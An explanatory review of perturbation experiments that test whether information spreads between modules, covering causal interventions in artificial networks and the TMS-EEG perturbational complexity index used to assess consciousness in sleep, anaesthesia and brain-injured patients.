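# Perturbation tests of whether information spreads through a neural network or stays inside its modules

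## What a perturbation experiment does and what counts as spread

A perturbation experiment disturbs one part of a running system and records what changes elsewhere. In neuroscience, researchers usually apply a pulse of light, electric current or magnetism and record the activity that follows in other cells. The complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse distinguishes waking from deep sleep and anaesthesia. Researchers now run similar experiments on artificial neural networks, where they can read and overwrite every number inside the system.

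Brains and many artificial networks consist at least partly of modules, which are parts whose units affect one another much more than they affect the rest of the network. Most of these experiments test whether information about an event in one module spreads to the others or stays where it arose. Wiring diagrams and recordings both give hints, but neither settles the question.

### Why watching is not enough

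Suppose two neurons, A and B, tend to fire together. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) lists the possible reasons: one may drive the other, a third cell may drive both, or the correlation may be an artefact of correcting for some other effect. A recording of A and B looks the same in each case.

In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) simulated two unconnected neurons and fed both the same slowly drifting signal from a source outside the recording. The usual regression gave a clearly positive weight from one neuron to the other, and the estimate stayed wrong however much data they added. They then simulated a laser that stimulated the first neuron at random times. Because the laser's timing does not depend on brain activity, any activity in the second neuron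 that correlates with the laser must have come through the first. An estimate based on this reasoning converged on the true weight of zero.

Passive recording can also miss real connections. Ogino, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience*, simulated a small system with a 10 Hz rhythm that persisted and a 40 Hz rhythm that died away. Once the 40 Hz rhythm had gone, the recording held almost no trace of the connections behind it, and the estimates of those connections were badly off. A single impulse restarted the 40 Hz rhythm, and the estimates improved.

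Causal inference distinguishes between seeing a variable take a value and setting it to that value. *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality* (2025) defines setting a variable as replacing the rule that normally determines it with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged. This removes all the arrows into the variable in the causal graph, so anything that still changes along with it must be downstream.

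In a brain, as Lepperød and colleagues point out, nobody can observe the identical trial with and without the intervention, so experimenters average over many trials. In an artificial network, every activation has exactly one value for a fixed input and a fixed intervention, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains. The experimenter can therefore run the network once, run it again from the same state on the same input with one internal value changed, and subtract one run's activations from the other's. The controlled change to the internal state is called the perturbation, and the difference between the two runs is called the response.

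For two runs to be "otherwise identical", they must also use the same random numbers. Many networks draw random numbers as they run, for instance to pick the next word. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, give a minimal example in which the output combines the experimenter's bit with a fair coin toss, so that flipping either one flips the output. If both runs use the same toss, the perturbation changes the output every time, but if each run has its own toss, the output carries no information about what the experimenter did. Both results are correct, because the first describes what the mechanism does and the second describes what an observer who cannot see the coin can learn from the output.

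### The networks

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units. Each unit computes its value from the values of other units, using connection weights set by training. In a recurrent network, the units' current values, which make up the network's state, feed into the next round of computation, so the next state depends on the current one as well as on new input. The state therefore works as a memory, and a disturbance to it can circulate through the network.

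Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention lets each position draw on earlier ones, and when the model writes text it keeps what it needs from them in a cache. A cache and a recurrent network's state are both memory states, meaning stored activity that later computation reads. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how a small change to the residual stream at one layer and position propagates through the remaining layers and can shift the final vector at that position and at every later one. The change cannot reach earlier positions because the architecture has no path to them.

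A mixture of experts replaces some of a transformer's layers with many parallel sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. These scores are routing signals, internal values that determine which parts of the network receive or process a piece of information. Changing a routing signal can redirect content without altering it.

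A workspace is a shared channel of limited capacity that sends its content to many modules. The idea comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) divides the process into uptake, which selects what enters the channel, and broadcast, which sends it to a wide range of modules. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021) implements this design in a network where specialist modules compete to write to the channel and all of them can read it. Such a channel guarantees a route between modules, but how the network uses that route depends on training.

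### Ways of intervening

The mildest perturbation is a kick, which adds a small amount to one internal value and lets the run continue. Ablation switches off a component by setting its output to zero, an average, or a value from another input. A transplant, usually called activation patching in the literature, replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from a run on another input.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a transplant. The experimenter runs a model on a clean prompt, where it behaves as wanted, and on a corrupted variant of the prompt, and saves the activations from the clean run. The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run, but overwrites a few chosen activations with their clean values. The difference between the two corrupted runs shows how much the clean values restore the behaviour. Activations can also be copied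 from the corrupted run into the clean one, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes this direction because it shows what breaks a behaviour rather than what restores it.

Ablation and transplant can give different results for the same channel. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained small language models whose modules communicate through a workspace, and in one variant they let the modules learn a second route as well. Zeroing the workspace in that variant made it look nearly unnecessary, but transplanting a message into it from another input still changed the answers. The second route could compensate for an empty workspace but did not hide the effect of a wrong message. A small ablation effect therefore cannot show that a channel is unused.

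### Reach, persistence, differentiation and use

The word "spread" conflates four properties of a response. Reach is how many parts of the system the response arrives at. Persistence is how long it lasts, measured, for example, in update steps for a recurrent network or in layers or tokens for a transformer. Differentiation is how much the parts differ in their responses. Use is whether a receiving part computes something new with the content it receives.

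A network of four units is enough to show how the first three differ. Let x(t) be the list of the four units' values at step t, and let the network follow x(t+1) = W x(t), where W is the table of weights. Each unit's next value is then a weighted sum of the current values. The perturbation adds 1 to unit 1's value.

Network A has two isolated pairs, units 1 and 2 and units 3 and 4. At each step, a unit's new value is 0.5 times its own value plus 0.3 times its partner's. One step after a perturbation of size 1 to unit 1, the response is 0.5 in unit 1 and 0.3 in unit 2. After two steps it is 0.34 in unit 1 (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.30 in unit 2. Network B adds two weak links of 0.1 to network A, one from unit 2 to unit 3 and one from unit 4 to unit 1. In network C, all sixteen weights are 0.2.

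| Network | Response after 3 steps (units 1 to 4) | Response after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A, isolated pairs | 0.26, 0.252, 0, 0 | 0.054, 0.054, 0, 0 |
| B, weakly linked pairs | 0.26, 0.252, 0.045, 0.009 | 0.060, 0.057, 0.034, 0.025 |
| C, uniform | 0.128, 0.128, 0.128, 0.128 | 0.027, 0.027, 0.027, 0.027 |

In A, the response reaches two units and never spreads further. In C, it reaches four units from the first step on. In B, the number of units reached depends on the cut-off for counting a response and on when the experimenter looks. At step 3, the response in B has reached two units with a cut-off of 0.05, as in A, three with a cut-off of 0.01, and all four with no cut-off. By step 10, the second pair of units accounts for a third of the total response, up from less than a tenth at step 3.

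A perturbation that reaches more units does not necessarily last longer. The four responses add up to the same total in A and C at every step (0.512 at step 3), because both networks lose a fifth of the total each time. C spreads that total over twice as many units. Pospisil and colleagues, who use the same linear rule for the fly brain, explain that certain patterns of activity, the eigenvectors of W, keep their shape from step to step and grow or shrink by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue. This factor determines how large and how lasting a pattern's effect is. The largest eigenvalue is 0.8 in A and in C. It is about 0.85 in B because the extra links form a loop that feeds some of the activity back.

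Some of the apparent persistence in unit 1 depends on unit 2. If the experimenter holds unit 2 at its unperturbed value throughout, the response in unit 1 after three steps is 0.125 instead of 0.26. The difference of 0.135 is the part of the response that passed through unit 2 and returned. LuValle and colleagues use this kind of clamping to separate what a subsystem retains from what returns to it through its surroundings.

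C has the widest reach but no differentiation. All four units respond identically, and they would respond the same way to a kick of 1 to any other unit, so after one step the network's state doesn't show which unit was kicked. A's responses differ, but only because the kick reached just two of the four units, and those two responded almost equally. Only B has a response in every unit and differences among those responses.

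None of these numbers measures whether a unit uses the information it receives, meaning that the information's effect depends on what the unit already held. In a linear network none could, because the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs follows the same rule as the activity itself, and the ongoing activity cancels out. The unit's response to the perturbation is therefore the same whatever it already held. Measuring use requires a non-linear network and a different kind of test.

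### Reach in real systems

In the largest map of this kind from a living animal, the number of connections found depends heavily on the statistical cut-off. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons one at a time in the heads of 113 millimetre-long worms and imaged the activity of the other neurons. Of the 23,433 pairs they measured, only 1,310, or 6 per cent, passed a strict statistical test for a connection. Many other pairs showed activity that would have looked like a response in isolation, and the same stimulus often evoked a response on one trial and none on the next.

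Their responses sum over every path between two neurons, as the responses in the four-unit table do. The responses also agreed poorly with predictions from the worm's wiring diagram. Many pairs with a direct wired connection counted as functionally unconnected, and some pairs with hardly any predicted response gave large ones. Pospisil and colleagues took W from the fly's wiring diagram and concluded that the fly's brain works as a large collection of small, largely independent circuits, which would put it nearer to network A than to C. The poor agreement in the worm is a reason for caution about this result, which stimulation would have to confirm.

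Artificial networks have the opposite problem. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on a single neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, so such interventions only reproduce the architecture. With exact arithmetic and no noise, almost any perturbation changes almost everything after it by some tiny amount. A count of affected units is therefore almost useless on its own. To describe usefully how far a perturbation spreads, a report needs to give the size of the response, the cut-off for counting a unit as affected, and the time of measurement.

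### Hard cases

Network C is a simple example of a signal copied identically everywhere. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, built a larger example with 64 nodes under the same linear rule, 48 of them in four weakly coupled modules. The other 16 included a four-node workspace and, as a decoy, a four-node hub densely connected to everything. Kanai scored how evenly each group carries effects between all pairs of modules, with 1 as the maximum. The hub scored 0.926 and the workspace 0.934. Kanai also measured how many independent patterns could enter each group from the network and act back on it. The workspace carried nearly four (3.839) and the hub one (1.002), so the hub sent out the same single pattern whatever the modules sent in. A test that measures only reach would rate the two groups almost equally, and would pass a hub that can convey hardly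 any information to its modules.

In simple systems, either persistence or reach can also occur without the other. LuValle and colleagues studied rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and update by a fixed local rule. They flipped one bit and compared the run with an otherwise identical run without the flip. Under one rule, each cell keeps its own value, so the flipped bit lasts indefinitely but never affects a neighbour. Under another, each cell copies the cell beside it, so the change crosses the boundary of the test region and no difference remains inside.

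Chaotic noise is a harder case, because it scores well on three of the four properties. In a deep network, the difference between two nearly identical inputs can shrink or grow from layer to layer. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (Lesser and Chowdhury, 2026) computes the factor by which this difference changes per layer before any training. A difference that grows by 10 per cent a layer is 17 times as large after 30 layers, and one that shrinks by 10 per cent a layer falls to about 4 per cent of its original size. In a recurrent network where such differences grow, a tiny kick eventually changes every unit in its own irregular way, for as long as the network runs. Reach, persistence and differentiation are all high, even though no part of the network has used the kick.

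Complexity measures alone do not detect this. *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* (Schartner, Seth and colleagues, 2015) scores brain recordings by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new phrases met when a sequence is read from start to end. This score is highest when the sequence is entirely random. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) applies the same idea to the response to a magnetic pulse. It is highest when the response is both widespread and varied, and a chaotic response is also widespread and varied.

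A message can also arrive intact and have no effect on the receiver. Research on emergent communication, in which artificial agents learn to signal to one another, met this problem early. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) showed that agents can send informative messages about what they see or intend while the receivers ignore them, and found that most measures then in use assessed only the sender. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction within a single network, between information that an observer can decode from a part and information that the computation depends on. They cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. He and Wu found a similar case in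 a trained model that had a working broadcast channel but left it nearly unused.

A receiver can depend on a message without using it in the sense meant here. Use requires combining the message with something of the receiver's own (recombination), but the receiver may only pass on an answer computed elsewhere (relay). Measuring how much information gets through cannot settle whether a message is used. LuValle and colleagues show this with two simple controllers that must match their output to a random challenge. Both have the same error rates in sensing, internal transmission and action, so the same amount of information passes at every stage. One acts on the signal and succeeds in 78.8 per cent of cases, while the other acts on its opposite and succeeds in 21.2 per cent. Testing for use requires predicting beforehand which particular answer the receiver should produce if the content of the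 message is changed. Both an ignored message and chaotic noise fail this test.

The last case can be mistaken for isolation. A kick fades in network A because the units leak, but in other systems it fades because something corrects it. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind during a delay. The planning activity is present in both halves of the motor cortex. Briefly silencing one half disrupted its activity, which then quickly returned to the pattern it would have had. When the experimenters silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either half could maintain the plan, and the link between them let the intact half restore the other. Someone who kicked one half and measured a little later would have found no lasting response, even though the recovery depended on the connection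 between the modules.

Language models show a milder form of this. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that after they ablated attention heads, later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied with the input. The measured effect therefore combines what the heads did with how the rest of the network responded to their absence. A vanished response is evidence of isolation only if the experimenter has followed it from the first step and tried larger disturbances, including some that hit the possible source of the repair at the same time.

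## The brain-stimulation test the method comes from

A disturbance also dies out in the sleeping human brain, even though the connections that could carry it are intact. Neuroscientists found this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which an experimenter holds a coil against the head and sends a brief current through it. The changing magnetic field induces an electric field in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and makes neurons there fire. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the activity that follows through electrodes on the scalp.

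The pulse acts on the cortex directly, so the person doesn't have to see, hear, understand or do anything. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, explains that this matters for patients with severe brain injuries because they may have lost the pathways into the brain as well as those out of it. A patient who does not respond to a command may therefore still be conscious.

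### The same pulse in waking and in deep sleep

In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005) investigated why consciousness fades in sleep even though the brain stays active. In non-REM sleep, the stages without the rapid eye movements typical of dreaming, cortical neurons fire nearly as often as in quiet waking, and activity in distant areas remains correlated. Yet people woken from non-REM sleep early in the night often report little or no experience.

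The experimenters stimulated the right premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare movements, in six people who lay with their eyes closed and gradually fell asleep. They gave a pulse about every two seconds. When the people were awake, the area under the coil responded within about 15 milliseconds, and a sequence of waves then spread to connected areas several centimetres away, some in the other hemisphere. The activity lasted about 300 milliseconds. In non-REM sleep, the first wave was twice as large but stayed in the stimulated area, and all activity tied to the pulse had ended by 150 milliseconds. In the light sleep between waking and non-REM sleep, the response spread to the matching area of the other hemisphere but no further.

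During sleep, the response started larger but spread less far and ended sooner. An experimenter who recorded only under the coil would have concluded that the sleeping cortex was more responsive than the waking one, and one who looked only for correlations between areas would have found no breakdown.

### From a response to one number

Maps of this kind are hard to compare between people. Later experiments also found that in some unconscious people the response did spread, but it was the same in every area. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues designed the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to give a low score both when the response stays local and when it spreads but is the same everywhere (*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, 2013).

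The calculation starts from recordings of many repetitions of the same pulse, 150 in one example. Averaging the recordings cancels most of the activity unrelated to the pulse, because that activity differs from trial to trial, and keeps the activity that reliably follows the pulse. It also cancels any effect of the pulse that takes a different course on each trial.

The next step is to estimate where in the cortex the activity arose. Each scalp electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many places, and 60 electrodes cannot determine the current at a much larger number of points. Casali and colleagues therefore combined a model of how the head conducts electricity with a rule that favours solutions with little total current. They then used a statistical test to determine whether the current at each estimated source and moment exceeded what chance fluctuations would produce. The result is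 a table with a row for each source and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds. Each entry is one if the source was significantly active at that moment and zero otherwise.

The last step measures how far this table can be compressed by counting its Lempel-Ziv phrases, c, with the whole table read as a single sequence. Each phrase is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before, and a leftover piece at the end counts as one more. Long sequences contain more phrases than short ones, and a sequence with few ones contains fewer than a balanced one, so Casali and colleagues corrected for both:

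PCI = c × log2(L) / (L × H)

L is the number of entries in the table. H is the entropy, −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p), where p is the fraction of ones. H is 1 when ones and zeros are equally common and 0 when all entries are the same. A long random sequence has about L × H / log2(L) phrases, so the formula divides the count by the number expected for a random sequence with the same fraction of ones, which gives a maximum of 1 for long sequences.

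We can work through the four-unit networks from the previous section by hand. We write 1 wherever a response at steps 1 to 3 exceeds 0.02 and 0 elsewhere, then read the table row by row, starting with unit 1. In network B, units 1 and 2 are above the threshold at all three steps, unit 3 crosses it at step 2, and unit 4 never does, which gives 111, 111, 011 and 000.

| Network | Sequence | Phrases | c | H | Normalised score |
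|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, uniform | 111111111111 | 1 · 11111111111 | 2 | 0 | undefined |
| A, isolated pairs | 111111000000 | 1 · 111110 · 00000 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B, weakly linked pairs | 111111011000 | 1 · 111110 · 1100 · 0 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.30 |

The raw count ranks the networks in the intended order. C has the widest reach but the lowest count, because every entry after the first 1 repeats it. B has the highest count, because the late arrival in unit 3 breaks the pattern. The normalised scores are less useful for sequences this short. B scores above 1, which is the maximum only for long sequences, and C has no score because the formula divides by its entropy, which is zero.

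The real procedure sets its threshold with a statistical test rather than a fixed cut-off, and its table is far larger than the one in this example. Casali and colleagues also sorted the sources by their total activity, which places similar rows side by side. This affects the score because a Lempel-Ziv count depends on the order of the entries. If the example is read column by column, one step at a time, the sequences for C, A and B have 2, 4 and 5 phrases instead of 2, 3 and 4. Laboratories can therefore compare their scores only if they read their tables in the same way.

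PCI needs a special rule when the entropy, H, is near zero. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) set PCI to 0 whenever H was 0.08 or less, interpreting this as no significant response to the pulse. An entropy of 0.08 corresponds to about one active entry in a hundred, roughly what a test at the 1 per cent level produces by chance. But H is just as low when 99 entries in a hundred are active. Under this rule, network C would score 0 even though every unit in it responded.

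### Validation in people who could report, and in patients

Casali and colleagues computed the index for 208 sessions in 52 people. Of the 32 healthy volunteers, 24 served as their own controls because they also underwent stimulation in non-REM sleep or under anaesthesia with midazolam, propofol or xenon.

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, in non-REM sleep or anaesthetised | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
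| Healthy, lightly sedated with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Patients in a vegetative state, which doctors now usually call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show only reflexes. Minimally conscious patients show some purposeful behaviour, such as following an object with their eyes, but cannot communicate. Locked-in patients are fully aware but almost completely paralysed. The two who were tested could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, but they scored as high as healthy people who were awake, so the index does not simply measure the ability to move.

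Among healthy people, there was a wide gap between waking and unconscious scores, and neither the stimulated area nor the pulse strength significantly affected the waking scores. Among patients, the gap was only 0.01, between the highest vegetative score (0.31) and the lowest minimally conscious score (0.32), with six people in each group. Casali and colleagues described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for a larger, independent sample.

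*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) provided that sample. It first set a cut-off for the index using 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate, and whose own reports could therefore confirm whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. Because the cut-off was chosen using these same people, the perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems, and the patients who could not communicate were the harder test.

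Sinitsyn and colleagues report that, among those 81 patients, the index exceeded the cut-off of 0.31 in 36 of the 38 who were minimally conscious (94.7 per cent). Of the 43 unresponsive patients, 13 showed no measurable response to the pulse, 21 had a response of low complexity, and 9 scored above the cut-off. The researchers then repeated the test with the same cut-off on 24 patients in Moscow, and the people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. Scores were high in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones.

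Each patient's result is the highest score from any stimulated site, on the reasoning that one suitable site is enough to show what the cortex can do. The number of sites tested therefore matters. Half of the Moscow patients were stimulated at only one site because they tired too quickly or had too much damaged cortex, and Sinitsyn and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered some scores. A low score can also result from stimulating the wrong place, since a pulse to a lesion evokes no measurable response.

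Nobody can yet directly check the high scores among unresponsive patients. These patients may be conscious but unable to show it, or the scores may be errors. The Moscow group knew the six-month outcomes for three of its four cases. One patient had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. Three cases are too few to settle the question, and even a conscious patient might never regain the ability to respond.

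Boly (2026), who helped develop the 2013 index, is more confident. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* calls PCI the most sensitive and specific electrophysiological index of consciousness and reports that trials at several hospitals are now testing it at the bedside. The article's figure of about 95 per cent is how often the test detects consciousness in patients whose purposeful behaviour already reveals it to a doctor. The figure is little evidence of the test's accuracy in patients who show no such behaviour.

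### Ketamine and dreams

Consciousness is most clearly separate from responsiveness in healthy people who are having an experience but cannot respond. Ketamine anaesthesia leaves people unresponsive, yet many describe dreams afterwards. *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) compared the three anaesthetics in 18 healthy volunteers. Those given propofol or xenon had a low PCI under anaesthesia and reported no experience on waking, while those given ketamine had a high PCI and reported long, vivid dreams unrelated to their surroundings. All of them had been unresponsive, so PCI cannot merely measure responsiveness.

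These reports come from memory, so people would report no experience whether a drug prevented the experience or only blocked the memory of it. The comparison cannot rule out that propofol and xenon only blocked the memory.

Evidence from natural dreaming agrees but is weaker. In the 2013 study, Casali and colleagues could follow only one sleeper through every stage. The score was 0.39 at sleep onset, fell into the unconscious range in non-REM sleep, and rose to 0.46 in REM sleep. The sleeper woke from REM sleep and described a dream.

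The two drugs with low scores produced quite different responses. Sarasso and colleagues found that the response under propofol was a small slow wave that stayed near the stimulated site. The response under xenon was a large slow wave that covered the cortex and looked much the same everywhere. Casali and colleagues produced both patterns in one sleeping volunteer by changing the strength of the pulse. An electric field of 90 volts per metre at the cortex produced a local response with a PCI of 0.21. A field of 160 volts per metre produced a global response with a PCI of 0.23, in which many regions were active together for a few hundred milliseconds. When the same volunteer was awake, the weaker pulse gave a PCI of 0.51.

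These two recordings are the best argument for including differentiation in the measure. The stronger pulse would have seemed to restore communication across the sleeping cortex if the measure had counted only how far the response spread.

### What the single number hides

The same recordings also show that a low PCI can mean either that the response stayed in one place, as in network A, or that it spread everywhere in the same form, as in network C. We need to tell these cases apart to know whether a system's modules exchange information, and the table of sources and times is more informative for that than the PCI computed from it.

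Virmani and Nagaraj (2016) make a related criticism in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*. Casali and colleagues present PCI as a joint measure of integration and differentiation, but they do not derive how much of each a given value represents. The idea came from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, though Virmani and Nagaraj consider the formal link to that theory weak. They also object that each score is calculated from averaged responses to one kind of disturbance at one target. Casali and colleagues found no effect of stimulation site in healthy volunteers, which partly answers this objection, but only for the five areas they stimulated.

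The concern about integration is justified because the formula can give a high score even when most of the system does not respond. Suppose that only a tenth of the sources respond, but each of them switches on and off at random, so that 5 per cent of all entries are ones. For a long table of this kind, c × log2(L) / L is about 0.1 and the entropy is 0.29. The score is therefore about 0.35, which is above the human cut-off. Local responses in sleep score low because they are simple as well as local. The cut-off therefore depends on local cortical responses being simple, and the formula does not guarantee that this is true of other systems.

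EEG also limits what the test can show. Scientific American's *A New Method to Measure Consciousness Discovered* notes that there is about one electrode for every billion neurons, which makes EEG a very narrow and indirect channel. The article says this may be enough for a yes-or-no judgement. It is too narrow to show what any group of neurons does with the activity that reaches it.

A high PCI score shows that the cortex can carry a varied disturbance to many places, but not that any area used the disturbance to compute something new. A single pulse evokes a strong response that is specific to the stimulated area, but Boly notes that it typically causes no particular change in what the person experiences. The volunteers in the 2005 sleep experiment did not notice the pulses either.

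### Why the sleeping cortex falls silent

*State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings in which single cortical neurons fired about as readily in deep sleep as in waking when an electrode injected current into them. Sounds also evoked similar early responses in the auditory cortex in both states. The responses differ later, when activity would normally pass to other areas and back.

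The leading explanation is that cortical neurons in deep sleep fall silent after a burst of activity. During waking, the brainstem supplies the cortex with chemicals that keep its neurons excitable. During sleep this supply drops, and firing then triggers stronger potassium currents that push the neuron away from its firing threshold. The neuron stays silent for up to a few hundred milliseconds, called an OFF-period. A pulse makes neurons fire and so triggers the silence that ends its effect. This also explains why a stronger pulse does not help, since it only makes more neurons fire and then fall silent.

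Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, looked for such silences in 16 unresponsive patients whose eyes were open but whose PCI scores were low. They used a drop in EEG power at frequencies above 20 cycles per second as a sign of silence. The drop occurred in every patient, beginning about 103 milliseconds after the pulse, and in sleeping volunteers, beginning at about 127 milliseconds. It did not occur in any of the 20 healthy people who were awake.

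They then measured how long the EEG near the stimulated site kept a fixed timing relative to the pulse from trial to trial, which indicates how long the pulse has a reliable effect. After stimulation of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, the fixed timing lasted 248 milliseconds in healthy people who were awake and 167 in the patients. When PCI was computed over longer and longer windows, it rose for about 272 milliseconds in the awake people but levelled off at 197 in the patients, and it levelled off earlier when the silence came earlier.

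That is a correlation across patients whom Rosanova and colleagues selected for their low scores, so it cannot show that the silence causes the low complexity. One patient they followed through recovery gives stronger support. As the patient regained consciousness, the silence weakened, the effect of the pulse lasted longer, and PCI rose into the range seen in healthy, awake people. If the explanation is right, some of these patients still have working connections, but their neurons stop firing too soon, a problem that is in principle reversible.

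Computer models show how small changes in neurons could produce the effect. Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, simulated 10,000 neurons, four fifths of them excitatory, and then linked 68 such populations according to the wiring of a human brain. Whether activity could sustain itself depended on how long inhibitory signals lasted and how strongly firing made a neuron less excitable. Propofol prolongs inhibition, and raising the decay time of inhibition from 5 to 7 milliseconds left silence as the only stable state. Making neurons even less excitable after firing, as happens in sleep, had the same effect. In both cases the network alternated between activity and silence, and the whole-brain version responded less to stimulation.

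The model represents ketamine and xenon in the same way, because both shorten excitatory signals by blocking the same type of receptor. In people, however, xenon gave a low PCI and ketamine a high one. This difference must therefore come from the dose or from the drugs' other effects.

### What recordings inside the brain add

Recordings in mice complicate the account of silence. In *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* (2023), Claar, Rembado and colleagues stimulated the cortex through a fine wire while recording from 30 electrodes on the skull and from hundreds of individual neurons along thin probes in the brain. In awake mice, a pulse to the deep layers of the cortex caused a burst of firing within 25 milliseconds, then about 125 milliseconds of near silence, and then a second, longer wave of firing. The thalamus, a structure deep in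 the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, went through the same sequence. Claar and colleagues infer from the relative timing that bursts in the thalamus restart the cortex and produce the late part of the EEG response. Both the silence and the second wave disappeared under the anaesthetic isoflurane.

In these mice, then, silence after the pulse was a feature of waking. Rosanova and colleagues never saw it in awake people, but they stimulated through the skull and identified silence from scalp recordings. The two results are compatible if what matters is whether activity resumes after a pause. In that case, the low complexity of the sleeping cortex may depend as much on the thalamus as on the cortex.

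In the same experiment, how far a response appeared to spread depended strongly on which signal was measured. In one mouse, the voltage response in the visual cortex, far from the wire, was a third as large as the one near the wire, but the firing response was only about a seventeenth as large. When the pulse went to the upper layers, voltages still changed in distant areas, but Claar and colleagues detected no change in firing there. Voltages partly reflect incoming signals and currents that spread passively through tissue, so an EEG map can show a response in areas where few neurons have fired.

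Researchers have adapted PCI to several preparations of this kind. Claar and colleagues describe earlier work in which the index was high in awake rats and low in anaesthetised ones. They also describe work that computed it from electrodes spanning the layers of the cortex in freely moving rats and mice. In anaesthetised mice, the score fell as isoflurane concentration rose from light to medium to deep. For recordings from inside the human skull, Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues dropped the source estimate in *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity of brain responses* (2019). They reduced the response to a few main components and counted how often each moved between distinguishable states.

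Researchers can change one factor at a time in a slice of cortex kept in a dish. Cut off from the rest of the brain, slices spontaneously produce slow waves like those of deep sleep. Destexhe and colleagues describe experiments that applied the Lempel-Ziv step to the slices' responses to an electric pulse. In the sleep-like state, the pulse evoked a large, synchronised response that soon collapsed. When the experimenters added noradrenaline and a drug that mimics acetylcholine, two chemicals that promote arousal, the response travelled back and forth through the slice and the score rose.

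Kainate, which also excites the neurons, left the score nearly unchanged, so greater excitability alone was not enough to raise it. Blocking fast inhibition lowered the score. In a simulated slice, complexity peaked at an intermediate strength of inhibition. With too little inhibition, the neurons all fired together, and with too much, the disturbance could not spread. Varying the strength of inhibition in a small circuit can therefore produce both kinds of low score that Casali and colleagues had described in whole brains.

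Cultures of dissociated neurons, which grow in a dish without the layers and columns of real cortex, gave a weaker result. Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, suppressed the slow waves with a similar drug. The complexity of spontaneous activity rose markedly, but PCI rose only moderately. They suggest that the chemistry of waking may not be enough without a suitable circuit architecture.

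### Whether resting activity would do as well

TMS with EEG requires expensive equipment and trained staff, and a session with a patient takes up to three hours. A measure of spontaneous activity would be much easier to use, and there are several candidates. Schartner and colleagues found that the Lempel-Ziv complexity of spontaneous EEG, described in the previous section, falls under propofol. Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019), in *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*, tested a measure of how steeply EEG power declines with frequency under propofol, xenon and ketamine.

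Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, suggest why resting measures might work. They simulated 84 connected brain regions and varied the coupling, or how strongly the regions influenced one another. With weak coupling the regions acted almost independently, and with strong coupling they settled into one fixed pattern. With intermediate coupling, groups of regions kept forming and dissolving. A simulated pulse increased complexity most at intermediate coupling, by up to five times, and the correlations between regions also changed most over time there. If one setting controls both effects, a resting recording should provide the same information as a pulse.

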